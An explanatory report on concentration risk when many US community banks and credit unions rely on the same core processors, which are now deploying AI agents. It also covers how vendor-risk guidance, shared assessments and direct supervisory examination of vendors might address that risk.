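# Concentration risk when many small banks and credit unions share one AI-using vendor

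## Why small banks and credit unions share a few vendors, and what AI agents now do there

Concentration risk arises when many institutions, or many functions of one institution, depend on the same supplier. It is an old worry in American banking, and it applies especially to community banks and credit unions, which buy most of their technology instead of building it. Regulators often put the upper limit for a community bank at $10 billion in assets. A credit union is a nonprofit cooperative, owned by its members, that takes their deposits and lends to them. The United States has a little over 4,000 insured banks and savings institutions and about as many insured credit unions. Most are small, and most rent their software for account records, payments and back-office work from the same few companies. In 2026 those companies began putting AI agents into that software, so a single agent, with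 any faults it has, could soon be running in hundreds of institutions.

### One card payment, from purchase to posted balance

A small bank or credit union needs its core processor more than any other supplier. This company runs the system that holds the institution's accounts, balances and transactions. US regulators call it a "core service provider".

When a credit union member buys $40 of groceries with a debit card, the store's terminal sends the card number and the amount to the store's payment processor, which passes them to a card network. The network routes the request to the company that processes cards for the credit union. That company checks that the card is active, scores the purchase for fraud and compares the amount with the member's available balance, which comes from the core. If the purchase passes these checks, an approval returns along the same route within a second or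 two, and the core places a $40 hold on the account. The member can no longer spend that $40, although no money has yet moved between institutions.

The rest usually happens within a day or two. The store's processor submits the purchase for collection, the network works out what each institution owes the others, and the credit union pays what it owes through a settlement account. The core then lifts the hold, subtracts $40 from the member's account and writes the matching entry in the credit union's books. The member's phone app reads the new balance from the core. The core also calculates interest, charges fees, produces statements and supplies the figures for regulatory reports, so a mistake in it shows up nearly everywhere else.

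One company often fills several of these roles, though separate companies can fill each. At Fiserv's investor day in May, transcribed in the company's *Schedule 14A* (2026), a securities filing, then co-president Takis Georgakopoulos described a purchase in which Fiserv issued the card, served the merchant, ran the debit network and hosted the account that received the money. He said that "this entire transaction never leaves our platform" and presented this as a selling point, with better approval rates, less fraud and faster handling of disputes. It also means that an outage or error at Fiserv could affect every stage of the sale.

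### Why they rent, and from whom

Small banks and credit unions share vendors mostly because of cost. A bank with $500 million in assets that earns a fairly typical one percent on them makes about $5 million a year. Fiserv said on its August earnings call that it would spend over $100 million extra on its technology infrastructure in the second half of 2026 alone (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). No small bank can spend that much, but each needs a core banking system that works, connects to the card networks and keeps up with changes in the law.

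Banks that buy a vendor's core system go on to buy its other products. Manasquan Bank in New Jersey, with $3.5 billion in assets, began with one Fiserv product in 1991 and now uses 36. Fiserv told investors that its core clients buy an average of ten other products, and that each dollar of core revenue brings in another $2.70 from the rest of its financial business. This makes sense for a bank with a small technology staff, because the products already connect to each other and there is one company to call, but it also makes the bank depend on one supplier for many of its functions.

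Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry lead the US market. Mike Lyons, Fiserv's chief executive in May, called it the largest core provider, with a 25 percent share and 3,000 customers. He didn't say what the 25 percent was a share of. Three thousand institutions would be more than a third of all US banks and credit unions, so either the percentage measures something else, perhaps accounts or revenue, or the customer count includes other kinds of institutions. The percentage is best treated as Fiserv's own estimate of its market position.

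FIS describes itself as the system of record for thousands of financial institutions but doesn't give a US core share to compare with Fiserv's. Jack Henry has 7,400 client institutions, according to the title of Pape (2026), *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions*. That number includes buyers of any Jack Henry product, and fewer than 2,000 institutions run its core systems.

The number of institutions that use any of a vendor's products may matter more for concentration risk than the vendor's share of core systems. Fiserv reported that 80 percent of US banks and credit unions used at least one of its products. Jack Henry has 7,400 clients, and if nearly all of them are US banks and credit unions, roughly two thirds of the country's institutions buy something from both vendors. A bank that keeps its accounts with one vendor can therefore be unable to pay bills when another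 fails.

The counts also leave out some dependence. Lyons told investors that the American Bankers Association's survey of core providers had ranked Fiserv last, while a partner that resells DNA, Fiserv's largest core, came first. A bank that signs with the reseller still runs on Fiserv's code, but Fiserv may then be its fourth party, meaning that Fiserv supplies the bank's vendor and has no contract with the bank.

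Fiserv's 3,000 core customers are spread over sixteen systems, the result of decades of acquisitions. This limits the concentration risk, because a bug in one core's code need not exist in the other fifteen. Fiserv had planned to fold the sixteen into five, lost clients over it, and has now promised not to force anyone to move. But the variety protects clients less and less as Fiserv adds products that work across all the cores. Dhivya Suryadevara, the other co-president in May, said the company now designs features as modules that plug into any core, to avoid building everything sixteen times. Its plan to offer buy-now-pay-later on debit cards, due in early 2027, covers 3,000 card issuers in a single launch.

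### Credit unions that own their vendor

Credit unions can also get services through a credit union service organization (CUSO), a company owned by one or more credit unions that serves credit unions or their members. Federal rules let a federal credit union invest about one percent of its capital and savings in CUSOs and lend them about another one percent.

Credit unions pool resources because most are too small to pay for their own fraud desk, night-time call center or card operation. The median US credit union holds well under $100 million in assets. As cooperatives, credit unions also cannot raise the money by selling shares on the stock market. By setting up a company together, they spread the fixed costs, bargain as a single large buyer with card networks and software makers, and keep the profits and the board seats.

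Velera, the biggest CUSO in payments, was formed in 2024 by the merger of two older CUSOs, PSCU and Co-op Solutions. By its own count, it serves more than 4,000 financial institutions. Its services include card processing, fraud monitoring and call centers. CU\*Answers, in Michigan, is owned by credit unions and runs a core system for them. Ownership gives these clients a vote that a Fiserv customer lacks, but it doesn't reduce the number of institutions disrupted when the shared system fails.

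Small banks in other countries also share processors. Germany's savings banks use Finanz Informatik, which their own group owns, and the country's cooperative banks use Atruvia. In India, many cooperative and rural banks have relied on C-Edge Technologies, which Tata Consultancy Services and State Bank of India set up together.

### What makes software an agent

Banks have automated their work for decades, mostly with fixed rules that a person writes in advance. For example, a program might copy eight fields from the loan file into the core every night, and if one is blank, stop and put the file in a queue. The program handles the same input the same way every time, and an auditor can read the rule.

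An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps and can act in other systems, for example by changing a record or sending a payment. Someone gives it a goal, such as setting up a new loan, and the agent works out the steps. If it finds a blank field in the loan record, it may open the signed contract, find the missing figure, compare it with the approval memo and fill it in. Srini Krish, who heads technology for Fiserv's banking business, says in Fiserv's *From Assistance to Action* that an agent "can plan, decide, act and adjust across systems to reach a goal".

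The agent's appeal is that the loan file no longer waits in the queue. But nobody wrote down the agent's step beforehand, so nobody reviewed it, and a new version of the model or a small change in its instructions can lead the agent to handle the next file differently. Testing an agent on a hundred loans gives evidence about how it will handle the next one, but that evidence is less conclusive than reading a written rule.

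Small institutions will mostly use AI agents through their vendors. The Paypers (2026) points out that community banks and credit unions without the means to develop AI themselves can more easily get it through the platforms they already use. They then also rely on the company that provides the AI model the vendor's agent runs on. According to Pape, the three big core processors each chose a different model provider: Fiserv chose OpenAI, FIS chose Anthropic and Jack Henry chose Google.

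### Fiserv's agentOS

Fiserv launched agentOS on May 14, 2026, as a platform on which a bank or credit union can run agents built by Fiserv, by outside companies or, eventually, by the institution itself. In the launch release, Fiserv (2026) named six partner institutions, four Fiserv agents and nine outside partners, and said two of the six institutions were already running agents in a test phase. Several of the six exceed every usual size limit for a small bank; Bank OZK and SouthState each hold tens of billions of dollars in assets.

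The agent with the most consequential access handles new commercial loans, and First Interstate Bank is piloting it. It reads data from several of the bank's systems, checks the inputs and enters the loan into the Fiserv core, which is the bank's system of record. Jim Reuter, the bank's chief executive, described the pilot as "automating loan onboarding directly to our Fiserv core". A wrong interest rate or due date entered there would affect every later bill until someone noticed.

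Boulder Dam Credit Union in Nevada is piloting a more limited agent that gathers data from several systems and writes daily operational reports. It has cut the time per report from ten minutes to seconds. Fiserv's description doesn't mention the agent changing accounts. The two remaining Fiserv agents analyze deposits and sort anti-money-laundering alerts, but the launch release includes little more than their names.

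According to Fiserv's undated product page, each institution tests an agent on its own data, certifies it and moves it into live use itself. At the investor day, Suryadevara listed the controls on agents as identity checks, policy limits, masking of sensitive data, an audit log, a "human in the loop" and a kill switch. Fiserv also says that people must be able to intervene, override or stop an agent, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person to approve each action first. Fiserv's descriptions don't specify which actions must wait for a person, so each institution would have to settle that in its own configuration.

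Fiserv is building some of its agents with OpenAI. It runs its agentOS platform on Amazon Web Services through Bedrock, a service that offers models from several makers. According to the product page, the platform routes each task to the model that does it best for less money. A credit union using agentOS may therefore depend on OpenAI, Amazon and other model makers as fourth parties (its vendor's vendors), and the mix can vary from task to task.

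Fiserv expected agentOS to be widely available by August 2026, but whether it met that date is unconfirmed. On August 6 Georgakopoulos, by then chief executive, said that interest had grown to more than 100 institutions and that further news would come at Forum, the client conference that Fiserv (2026) had scheduled for August 17 to 19. The only firm evidence of use is still the two pilots. The product page asks interested institutions to submit information about themselves and wait for a reply. It also lists the tool that lets institutions build their own agents as "coming soon", although the May release had presented it as part of the platform.

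### FIS, Jack Henry and Abrigo

FIS's first agent works on financial crime and runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Banks must investigate suspicious transactions and report some to the government, and investigators spend most of their time collecting records from systems that do not connect. FIS (2026) said in its May 4 announcement that the agent will assemble the evidence when a case opens, compare it with known patterns of money laundering, and put the riskiest cases first. It may read transactions, payments, deposits, credit and customer activity in banks' cores, whether or not FIS runs them. The announcement does not include any power to change accounts, and an investigator makes every decision.

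That is the most cautious design among the products described here. But an investigator with 200 open alerts starts at the top of the agent's list, so a case the agent wrongly ranked near the bottom may get a brief or late review.

FIS has announced this agent but has not confirmed a launch. In May, BMO and Amalgamated Bank were developing it with FIS, which planned wider availability for the second half of 2026. FIS has not published results. Its announcement describes investigations shrinking to minutes, from "hours" in one place and from "days" in another, which seems more like an ambition than a measurement. FIS later plans to extend agents to credit decisions, new customers and fraud prevention, where their output would directly affect who gets a loan. FIS CEO Stephanie Ferris expects people to oversee AI decisions even when single steps run without human review, according to PYMNTS's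 *FIS CEO Says AI Raises the Stakes for Trust in Financial Services* (2026). That is less oversight than in the May announcement, under which the investigator makes every decision.

Pape reported on July 14 that Jack Henry was using Google's AI to defend its client institutions against security threats. This would be the widest deployment of the four if it reaches all 7,400 institutions. Defensive software has to read system activity. The harder question is whether it may also act, for example by blocking a connection or locking a user out, and whether the vendor or the institution approves that. A mistaken block that is a nuisance at one bank would be much more serious at thousands of banks on a Friday payday, so a client has good reason to ask for the answer in writing.

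Abrigo sells lending, risk and financial-crime software to more than 2,400 institutions, many of them community banks, but it does not run core banking systems. On July 8, Abrigo (2026) announced lending agents that collect documents, review data, handle exceptions and check quality from the first loan application to servicing. The agents read loan files and compare them with the institution's lending policy. They also complete tasks that older software only tracked, which implies that they can make some changes to a loan file, but Abrigo did not say whether they can write to a bank's core system.

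Abrigo promised "human oversight and institution-specific guardrails" and a full audit history, but did not say which steps need a person's approval. The company expected general availability in the third quarter of 2026, but the launch is also unconfirmed. Before general release, Abrigo estimated that the platform would reduce manual labor by more than 40 percent. Like Fiserv's agentOS, the platform runs on Amazon Web Services. Abrigo did not name a model provider in its announcement.

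### Agents on the vendor's side

The agents described above all work for the institution, which at least knows it has them. Vendors are also using AI in their own operations. Fiserv told investors it was testing a service portal where clients solved 95 percent of their problems themselves, and that the next step was for agents to resolve clients' support tickets. It is also using AI to rewrite the code of older platforms, and said AI had helped it build one new card feature in six weeks, a job that would once have taken more than five months.

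Credit unions do not certify these tools or move them into live use, because Fiserv uses them in its own operations. But a support ticket at a core processor can involve a fee setting or a file that failed to load, and a wrong fix could change what members see in their accounts. An institution that turned down every agent in the agentOS catalog would still be exposed to the ones its vendor uses to run the service.

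### Who supervises whom

In the United States, which agencies supervise a bank or credit union depends on its charter, the license under which it operates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined, and insures deposits at nearly all banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) charters and supervises federal credit unions. It also insures deposits at most state-chartered credit unions, which gives it some authority over them. State agencies license and examine state-chartered banks and credit unions alongside the relevant federal agency.

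Vendors don't hold bank or credit union charters, but the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine some of what they do. The two institutions already testing agentOS are a bank and a credit union, so they answer to different supervisors for their use of the same platform.

There are three main views of who should manage the risk. The first is that each institution should, because it chose the vendor and has to answer to its own customers. The second is that examiners should inspect the vendor directly, because one inspection can cover a fault that hundreds of clients share. The third is that the authorities that oversee the whole financial system should manage it, because a failure at a large enough vendor could be a systemic risk, one that disrupts the system enough to harm the wider economy.

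## The view that each institution should manage its own vendors

A bank that hires a company to post its payments is still responsible for keeping its customers' balances correct. For this reason, American regulators have long held that the bank should also choose the company carefully, monitor it and be ready to leave it, which the industry calls third-party risk management. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), the current federal version from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, states that using third parties "does not diminish or remove banking organizations' responsibilities" to operate safely and obey the law.

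Much of the industry agrees. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), a joint report by four trade groups, defended the approach in May. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote it with the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) and two financial technology groups, the American Fintech Council and the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards. ICBA represents small banks, while 85 percent of the Consumer Bankers Association's members hold more than $10 billion in assets. No credit union association signed the report. Fiserv and Anthropic took part in the roundtable behind it, but this did not mean they endorsed the report.

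### Why the institution should do the work

Each institution has the strongest reason to manage its vendors well. If a vendor posts a payroll file to the wrong accounts, the credit union's members call, its staff repair the balances and its managers explain the error to an examiner. Someone who inspected the vendor for every institution and missed the fault would lose far less.

An institution also knows things about itself that an outsider would have to learn. A delay in wire transfers is serious for a bank that handles many house purchases but hardly matters to a credit union that sends three wires a week. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC recognized in 2023 that an activity can be critical for one bank and not for another.

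On this view, the shared vendor mostly makes small institutions safer. A credit union with $400 million in assets may have three or four technology employees, perhaps none of whom works on security full time. A core processor can pay for a round-the-clock security team, outside testers who try to break in, and a second data center.

A shared vendor should therefore be compared with the systems small institutions would run without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 credit unions each ran their own system and each had a serious outage every two years, while a shared vendor had one every ten years that hit all 500. The separate systems would produce an average of 250 outages a year, and the shared one 50. A member of any of these credit unions would face one-fifth as many outages with the shared vendor. The shared vendor could be worse overall only if 500 outages on the same day do much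 more harm than 500 spread over two years. A single credit union has little reason to consider that extra harm, because it suffers one outage either way.

Credit unions that own their vendor have a further argument, because the board they elect can delay the release of an AI agent until clients have seen test results. But ownership gives less control as the company grows, and a small credit union has little influence over a business the size of Velera.

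### The 2023 guidance, from planning to termination

The 2023 guidance replaced separate documents that the three agencies had issued between 2008 and 2020. It applies to every bank they supervise. Like all supervisory guidance, it lacks the force of law, but examiners use it when they judge how well a bank manages its vendors.

The agencies organized their guidance around five stages in the life of a vendor relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination (RegReport, *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies*, 2023).

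In planning, a bank works out why it wants outside help, what could go wrong and whether its own staff can oversee the work. In due diligence, before signing, it investigates the vendor's finances, experience, security, legal record, plans for outages and reliance on subcontractors. The contract sets out how the bank will measure performance, when the vendor must report an incident, whether the bank may audit the vendor, who owns the data and who pays for mistakes. The bank monitors the vendor for as long as the contract lasts. At termination, the bank moves the work to another vendor, takes it in-house or gives it up, and in each case it needs its data back.

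The agencies wanted banks to put the most effort into what they called "critical activities". An activity may be critical if a vendor's failure to meet expectations would expose the bank to significant risk, significantly affect customers, or significantly affect the bank's finances or operations. Core processing meets all three criteria at almost any small bank.

Vendors sometimes refuse to answer a bank's questions. The agencies said the bank should then "identify and document any limitations of its due diligence", understand the resulting risk and consider ways to reduce it. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners quote this passage and complain that it gives a bank no practical remedy against a vendor with more market power.

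While the agencies were drafting the guidance, several commenters asked for a "safe harbor", a promise that examiners would not fault a small bank that lacked the resources to vet a vendor thoroughly. The agencies simplified some sections and acknowledged that a bank may have little negotiating power, but they kept the guidance relevant to banks of every size. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor and now its vice chair for supervision, said she could not support the guidance. She pointed out that the Federal Reserve's earlier version had come with practical tools to help banks apply it.

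In 2024, the agencies published a tool of this kind, a guide for community banks that covers the same five stages. The OCC said that using the guide is voluntary and warned that it does not anticipate every type of relationship or risk, according to the bulletin in InsuranceNewsNet's *Comptroller of the Currency issues bulletin on third party relationships*.

Banks told the trade groups that they like the detail in the 2023 guidance. When a vendor declines to hand over a security report, a bank can point to the passage on security and tell the vendor that federal regulators expect banks to ask. This is very useful to a small bank with no other leverage.

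The banks object to how examiners apply the guidance. They said some examiners treat it as a list of compulsory steps and want the same documentation for a minor supplier as for a core processor. The trade groups attribute this to incentives, because an examiner who demands too much paperwork faces almost no penalty, while one who misses a serious risk may suffer professionally. If they are right, shortening the guidance won't solve the problem by itself, because examiners can apply a shorter version just as cautiously.

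### The replacement proposed in September 2026

On September 11, 2026, the same three agencies and the NCUA proposed new guidance to replace the 2023 version. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the differences in *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies called the old text "overly detailed" and said they wanted banks and examiners to focus on material financial risks and violations of law.

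Four components replace the five stages. An institution would identify and assess its risks, oversee them in proportion to their significance, make informed decisions about the remaining risk, and set up suitable governance, meaning who decides and who reports to the board. Morrison Foerster finds that the components resemble the old life cycle but with much less detail. The lists of points to consider in contract negotiation and ongoing monitoring are gone.

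Institutions would look for "higher-risk" relationships instead of critical activities. A relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could result in a non-trivial violation of law or regulation, or if disruption is materially likely and could materially harm the institution's financial condition.

Morrison Foerster notes that many relationships would qualify under both the old test and the new one. The tests still differ in two ways that matter for shared vendors. Harm to customers no longer counts on its own. If a processor's fault delays customers' pay by a day, the bank may lose almost nothing, so the new test would cover the relationship only if the delay also broke a rule. Likelihood also counts under the new test, and concentration risk consists largely of improbable failures at reliable vendors. A bank could decide that its core processor poses no higher risk to its finances because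 it has not failed in fifteen years and is very unlikely to fail.

The proposal also gives institutions more discretion in other areas. Examiners would consider an institution's "reasonable judgment" about its own risks, and departing from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. The 2023 guidance called for a complete inventory of vendors. Under the proposal, an inventory "may be useful", and an institution could leave out low-risk suppliers such as auditors, law firms and building security. A young vendor with a short track record, or one that does not permit site visits, could still be acceptable if other factors compensated. That will help new AI companies sell to banks. A bank would still be liable for what its vendors do when they perform regulated banking work.

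The largest change for credit unions is that the guidance would cover them, since the NCUA did not join the 2023 version. The agencies extended the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Once the text is final, the bank agencies plan to rescind the 2023 guidance and the NCUA plans to rescind its own. The Federal Reserve has separately proposed a new guide, with the same comment deadline, that would apply only to the "traditional community banks" it supervises, whereas three agencies shared the 2024 guide. Also on September 11, the agencies issued a statement about supervising core providers. These providers sometimes give banks little transparency, according to Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026).

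The trade groups had asked in May for nearly the opposite of this proposal. They urged the agencies to keep the detail on due diligence, contracts and governance, and some banks feared that a more general text would make it harder to press vendors for information. The agencies and the trade groups agree that the institution should manage the vendor, but they disagree about what a small institution needs in order to do so. The agencies want to stop examiners from asking too much of it, and the trade groups also want to help it deal with vendors who provide too little. The agencies' approach may be enough for a large bank with its own lawyers, but a small institution would lose the list of contract terms, which is one of the few things it could show a vendor.

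### Concentration, subcontractors and AI

Both tests measure harm to the individual institution, so neither accounts for how many others use the same vendor. If one vendor error cost each of 500 banks $50,000, the total would be $25 million, but each bank's loss might be immaterial to that bank.

In the agencies' 2023 summary of comments, concentration came up mainly as a bargaining problem. Some commenters wanted more flexibility in dealing with vendors in concentrated industries and mentioned cloud computing. The OCC went further in a November 2025 request for information about core providers, writing that continued consolidation among vendors can reduce the competitive pressure on them. It also listed AI, alongside cloud storage, among the essential functions that support a bank's core systems. The request set no expectations for banks, however.

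Subcontractors received more attention in 2023. A bank should consider how much its vendor relies on them and how the vendor oversees them. In the trade groups' reading, a bank may need to monitor more closely when a subcontractor is integral to the service. They want the agencies to state more clearly that a bank should check its vendor's program for managing subcontractors but has no duty to examine the subcontractors themselves. Some roundtable participants thought the European Union and Singapore rules on subcontractors were too demanding.

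For AI agents, the line would run between the vendor and the model provider. A credit union using a Fiserv agent that runs on an OpenAI model would ask how Fiserv tests and supervises OpenAI's work, and would never approach OpenAI. This is realistic because the credit union has no contract with OpenAI, and the trade groups report that a bank can face legal hurdles in even asking to see its vendor's contract with a subcontractor. But if 500 credit unions each ask only Fiserv, they will have 500 separate assurances from Fiserv about the same model.

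In the introduction to the 2023 guidance, the agencies warned that vendors using "new technologies" may present elevated risks, but they did not single out AI. Three years later, the Consumer Bankers Association and its partners discussed AI in much more detail, pointing out that AI models change continuously, may behave differently from one setting to another, and are hard to validate once and for all. A vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply the information that due diligence calls for. At least one roundtable participant also worried about the precedent set by the agencies' revised model risk guidance, which excluded generative and agentic AI.

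Morrison Foerster's client alert comparing the 2023 and 2026 texts mentions no change on concentration, subcontractors or AI. Because the alert is a summary, this is only weak evidence that the proposal does not change them. The omission does suggest that the trade groups' request for a clear limit on subcontractor duties did not become one of the proposal's main features.

### A $400 million credit union gets an agent for payment exceptions

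A credit union with $400 million in assets might learn from its core processor that an AI agent will start handling payment exceptions next month. An exception is a payment that the core system cannot post automatically, such as a paycheck deposit with one wrong digit in the account number. Today a clerk finds the right member or returns the payment to the sender. The agent would do this in seconds, but would sometimes post money to the wrong member.

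The 2023 guidance covers only banks, so it doesn't formally apply to this credit union. In its letter on examination priorities for 2026, the credit union's regulator, the NCUA, still refers credit unions to a 2007 letter on evaluating third-party relationships. Under that letter, the credit union would assess the risks and plan, carry out due diligence, and then measure and monitor the vendor's work. These steps are sensible for an AI agent too, but the NCUA wrote them long before a vendor could add software that decides for itself how to fix a payment.

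A bank of the same size with the same processor would follow the 2023 guidance, and the credit union could choose to do the same. The bank would almost certainly class exception handling as critical, since mistakes directly affect customers' money. In planning, it would find out which exceptions the agent may resolve alone and decide which ones a clerk should still see. In due diligence, it would ask for error rates from testing, the name of the model provider, and the processor's procedure for model changes. It would try to amend the contract so that the processor must give notice of model changes, log each decision, and pay for misposted money. It would then check a sample of decisions every month and keep a clerk who can still do the work by hand in case it has to switch the agent off.

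That plan assumes the processor will wait for the bank before introducing the agent. If the processor handles exceptions as a service for all its clients, the bank may learn of the agent from one line in a notice of software changes. The contract is already in force, perhaps with four years left, and the processor has little reason to reopen it for one client. The bank then has full control over only one of the five stages, monitoring.

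Under the September 2026 proposal, the credit union would first assess whether the relationship is higher-risk. Suppose it has 60 exceptions every working day, or about 15,000 a year, and the agent misposts one payment in a hundred, or 150 a year. If those payments averaged $500 and the credit union recovered none of the money, it would lose $75,000 a year. That is 2.5 percent of the $3 million profit an institution of this size might earn. Its managers could reasonably decide that the loss is not material.

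They would still have to consider violations of law. Federal rules give consumers the right to have errors in electronic payments investigated and corrected by set deadlines. With 150 wrong payments a year and a small staff, the credit union could miss some of those deadlines. Deciding whether that would be "non-trivial" takes judgment, and the examiner would give weight to the credit union's own answer if it was reasonable.

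The word "disrupted" is also a problem. An AI agent that posts every payment on time but posts some to the wrong person has not disrupted the service in the ordinary sense. If the final guidance covers only interruptions, an institution could overlook the kind of failure most characteristic of AI agents. The agencies could fix this with a few words, and commenters have until December 16 to request the change.

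The credit union might write a two-page memo that estimates the errors, requires a clerk to review any exception above $2,000, requires a monthly sample check, names the person who can order the agent off, and records that the board accepts the remaining risk. This is less work than the 2023 stages and may protect members about as well. It is close to the trade groups' position that examiners should judge banks on their "circuit breakers", meaning the controls, contract rights and backup plans that let a bank notice a fault, isolate the system and carry on another way.

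If 500 similar credit unions received the same agent, they would together have 75,000 misposted payments a year and up to $37.5 million in losses, even though each would have reasonably judged its own share immaterial in a memo on file.

### Sharing the work of checking

Supporters of this view say small institutions can make up for their size by checking vendors together. The trade groups propose a "common app" for vendor assessments, modeled on the single form that American students send to many colleges. A vendor would answer one standard set of questions, the agencies would accept the answers as basic documentation, and each bank would add only the questions that depend on its own use of the product.

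Institutions can also form a group to manage vendor risk. The September proposal would recognize such consortia, and would let a bank rely on standard-setting organizations or on the findings of consultants, auditors and law firms. Credit unions have had a version of this for decades. An NCUA regulation lets a federal credit union represent others in dealings with an outside company, such as negotiations with vendors over shared services (NCUA, 2026). The NCUA proposed in February to revise the regulation; the outcome is unconfirmed.

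Monitoring probably benefits the most from institutions working together. Suppose one in ten of the agent's errors has the same hidden cause, and that cause affects one exception in a thousand. A credit union that checks 100 exceptions a month has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one such error, and if it does, it will probably take it for a fluke. Ten credit unions that pool their samples have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one. If all 500 clients pooled theirs, they would expect to find about 50 in the first month, and someone would notice what the errors had in common.

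The most ambitious plan comes from the FDIC, which wants to help set up an independent body to write standards for bank vendors and certify those that meet them. The body would probably be called the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization (BISDO). *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), by the law firm Clark Hill, describes a draft term sheet dated July 21. Independent assessors would check a vendor or a single product against the standards, and BISDO would publish a register of those that passed and monitor them afterward. The scope is wide enough to include old core systems and new AI models.

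A certificate could replace much of the due diligence that the credit union in the example cannot do well alone. An assessor with specialist staff could test the exceptions agent on thousands of payments and see documents that the processor would never send to each client. The credit union would then spend its limited time on its own settings, such as the $2,000 threshold.

But BISDO is still a draft, and Clark Hill expects the terms to change. The FDIC would provide the first funding, but nobody has settled who would pay later. The OCC may join, and the Federal Reserve has not said whether it will. Clark Hill names seven trade groups working with the FDIC, none of which represents credit unions specifically. It also asks whether BISDO would have the expertise and speed to certify new technology. That doubt is serious for products whose underlying models may change several times a year. Certification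 would be voluntary, and banks could keep using uncertified vendors. A core processor with thousands of clients under long contracts might see little reason to apply unless enough banks insisted on it.

### Five hundred similar files

The main objection to leaving vendor management with each institution is that the reviews repeat one another without revealing the combined risk. If 500 institutions review the same agent, they will send similar questions, receive the same standard packet from the vendor and write 500 similar files. The trade groups concede much of this, saying that banks already send the same vendors nearly the same requests, which burdens both sides "without producing meaningfully differentiated risk insight". None of the files would show that 500 institutions use the same vendor, because a client has no reason to know who the vendor's other clients are.

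Supporters reply that pooled standards would provide the understanding that individual clients lack. An assessor who did one thorough examination of the agent on everyone's behalf would understand it better than any client could, and a public register would list the products that had passed.

This answers half of the objection. Every client could learn from a good shared assessment whether the agent is sound, but not how many institutions depend on it or what would happen if they all lost it at once. The register in the term sheet would list vendors and products, and Clark Hill mentions no list of the institutions that use them. The looser inventories in the September proposal would not supply this information either. Core processors would presumably stay on any inventory, but a list of an institution's direct vendors need not include the model provider behind the agent.

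Shared assessment also creates a risk of common-cause failure in the checking as well as in the software, because all 500 clients may rely on the same mistaken certificate if the assessor misses a fault. Separate reviews offer some protection, but only if they are independent, and 500 reviews of the same vendor packet are closer to a single review. It is probably safer to combine one expert assessment with pooled results from actual use, since the clients' own payments would reveal faults that the assessor's test missed.

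A consortium of clients could collect those results without any new law if the vendor's contracts allowed it. Confidentiality is a practical obstacle, and the trade groups report that limits on sharing information already hinder due diligence. The vendor could compile the same figures more easily from its own logs, but it has a commercial reason not to publish its errors.

The trade groups do not think institutions can manage everything alone. Their report describes banks that "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere" when dealing with the largest cloud and AI companies. The groups suggest that banks report vendors that refuse to provide necessary information, so that regulators can spot patterns of refusal. If a critical vendor's refusal keeps a bank from setting up its circuit breakers, they want the agencies to step in "on behalf of the sector".

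## The view that supervisors should examine the vendor itself

Several regulators and some bankers want supervisors to examine shared vendors directly, because a core processor can refuse to give a credit union an AI agent's test results and still keep it as a client. The processor would find it much harder to refuse a federal bank examiner, because the law treats its work for a bank as if the bank did that work itself. An examiner at the vendor can also look at every client's records, while each client sees only its own.

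### What an examiner can find

In the example of 500 credit unions sharing one agent for payment exceptions, the agent misposts one payment in a thousand because of a hidden cause that a single client would probably not recognize. Together the clients send the agent about 625,000 exceptions a month, and it misposts about 625 of them for this reason. An examiner who randomly sampled 5,000 exceptions from the vendor's logs would expect to find five of these errors, and would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. After recognizing the pattern, the examiner could tell the vendor to search its logs for the rest.

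This assumes that the examiner can tell a wrong posting from a right one. An agent that sends a paycheck to the wrong member may well log the job as a success. The examiner would also need records of the clients' complaints and reversed payments, or a team to recheck the sample by hand.

A group of clients could find the same fault by pooling their own samples, but they would need the vendor's permission to see its logs. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners found that banks often fail to get even basic information or audit rights from dominant vendors. They ask examiners to stop criticizing banks for lacking information that no vendor will give them. That is fair to the banks, but if examiners stopped asking banks for the information and nobody else asked the vendor, only the vendor would have it.

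Examiners also learn who the vendor's other clients are. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Implementation of Interagency Programs for the Supervision of Technology Service Providers* (2012) required the agency leading each examination to obtain an accurate list of the vendor's customers and share it with the other two. With that list, the agencies could see that 500 institutions relied on the same vendor.

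### How the Bank Service Company Act works

The Bank Service Company Act gives federal bank regulators the same authority over certain services a vendor performs for a bank as they would have if the bank performed them itself. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) quotes the Act's provision that "such performance shall be subject to regulation and examination."

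The services covered by the Act include sorting and posting checks and deposits, calculating and posting interest, preparing statements, and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting or statistical work, so core processing is plainly covered. In November 2025 the OCC reminded core providers that it can examine certain services they perform for banks, according to Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks’ Engagement*. The authority extends only to services performed for banks. If a payments company also sells ordering software to restaurants, the Act gives examiners no reason to inspect that software.

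A bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing a contract for such services or starting to use them, whichever comes first. These notices could in principle help regulators map which banks depend on which vendors, but they name only the vendors a bank hires directly.

#### Who examines, and how often

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC examine vendors together. They coordinate through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which also includes the NCUA, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a committee of state regulators. Under the 2012 guidelines, one agency usually leads a vendor's examinations for two cycles in a row. The agencies supervise the largest and most complex vendors through a national program, and their regional offices handle the rest, jointly or in turn. States with their own power to examine vendors may take part. The agencies cannot charge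 vendors for the examinations.

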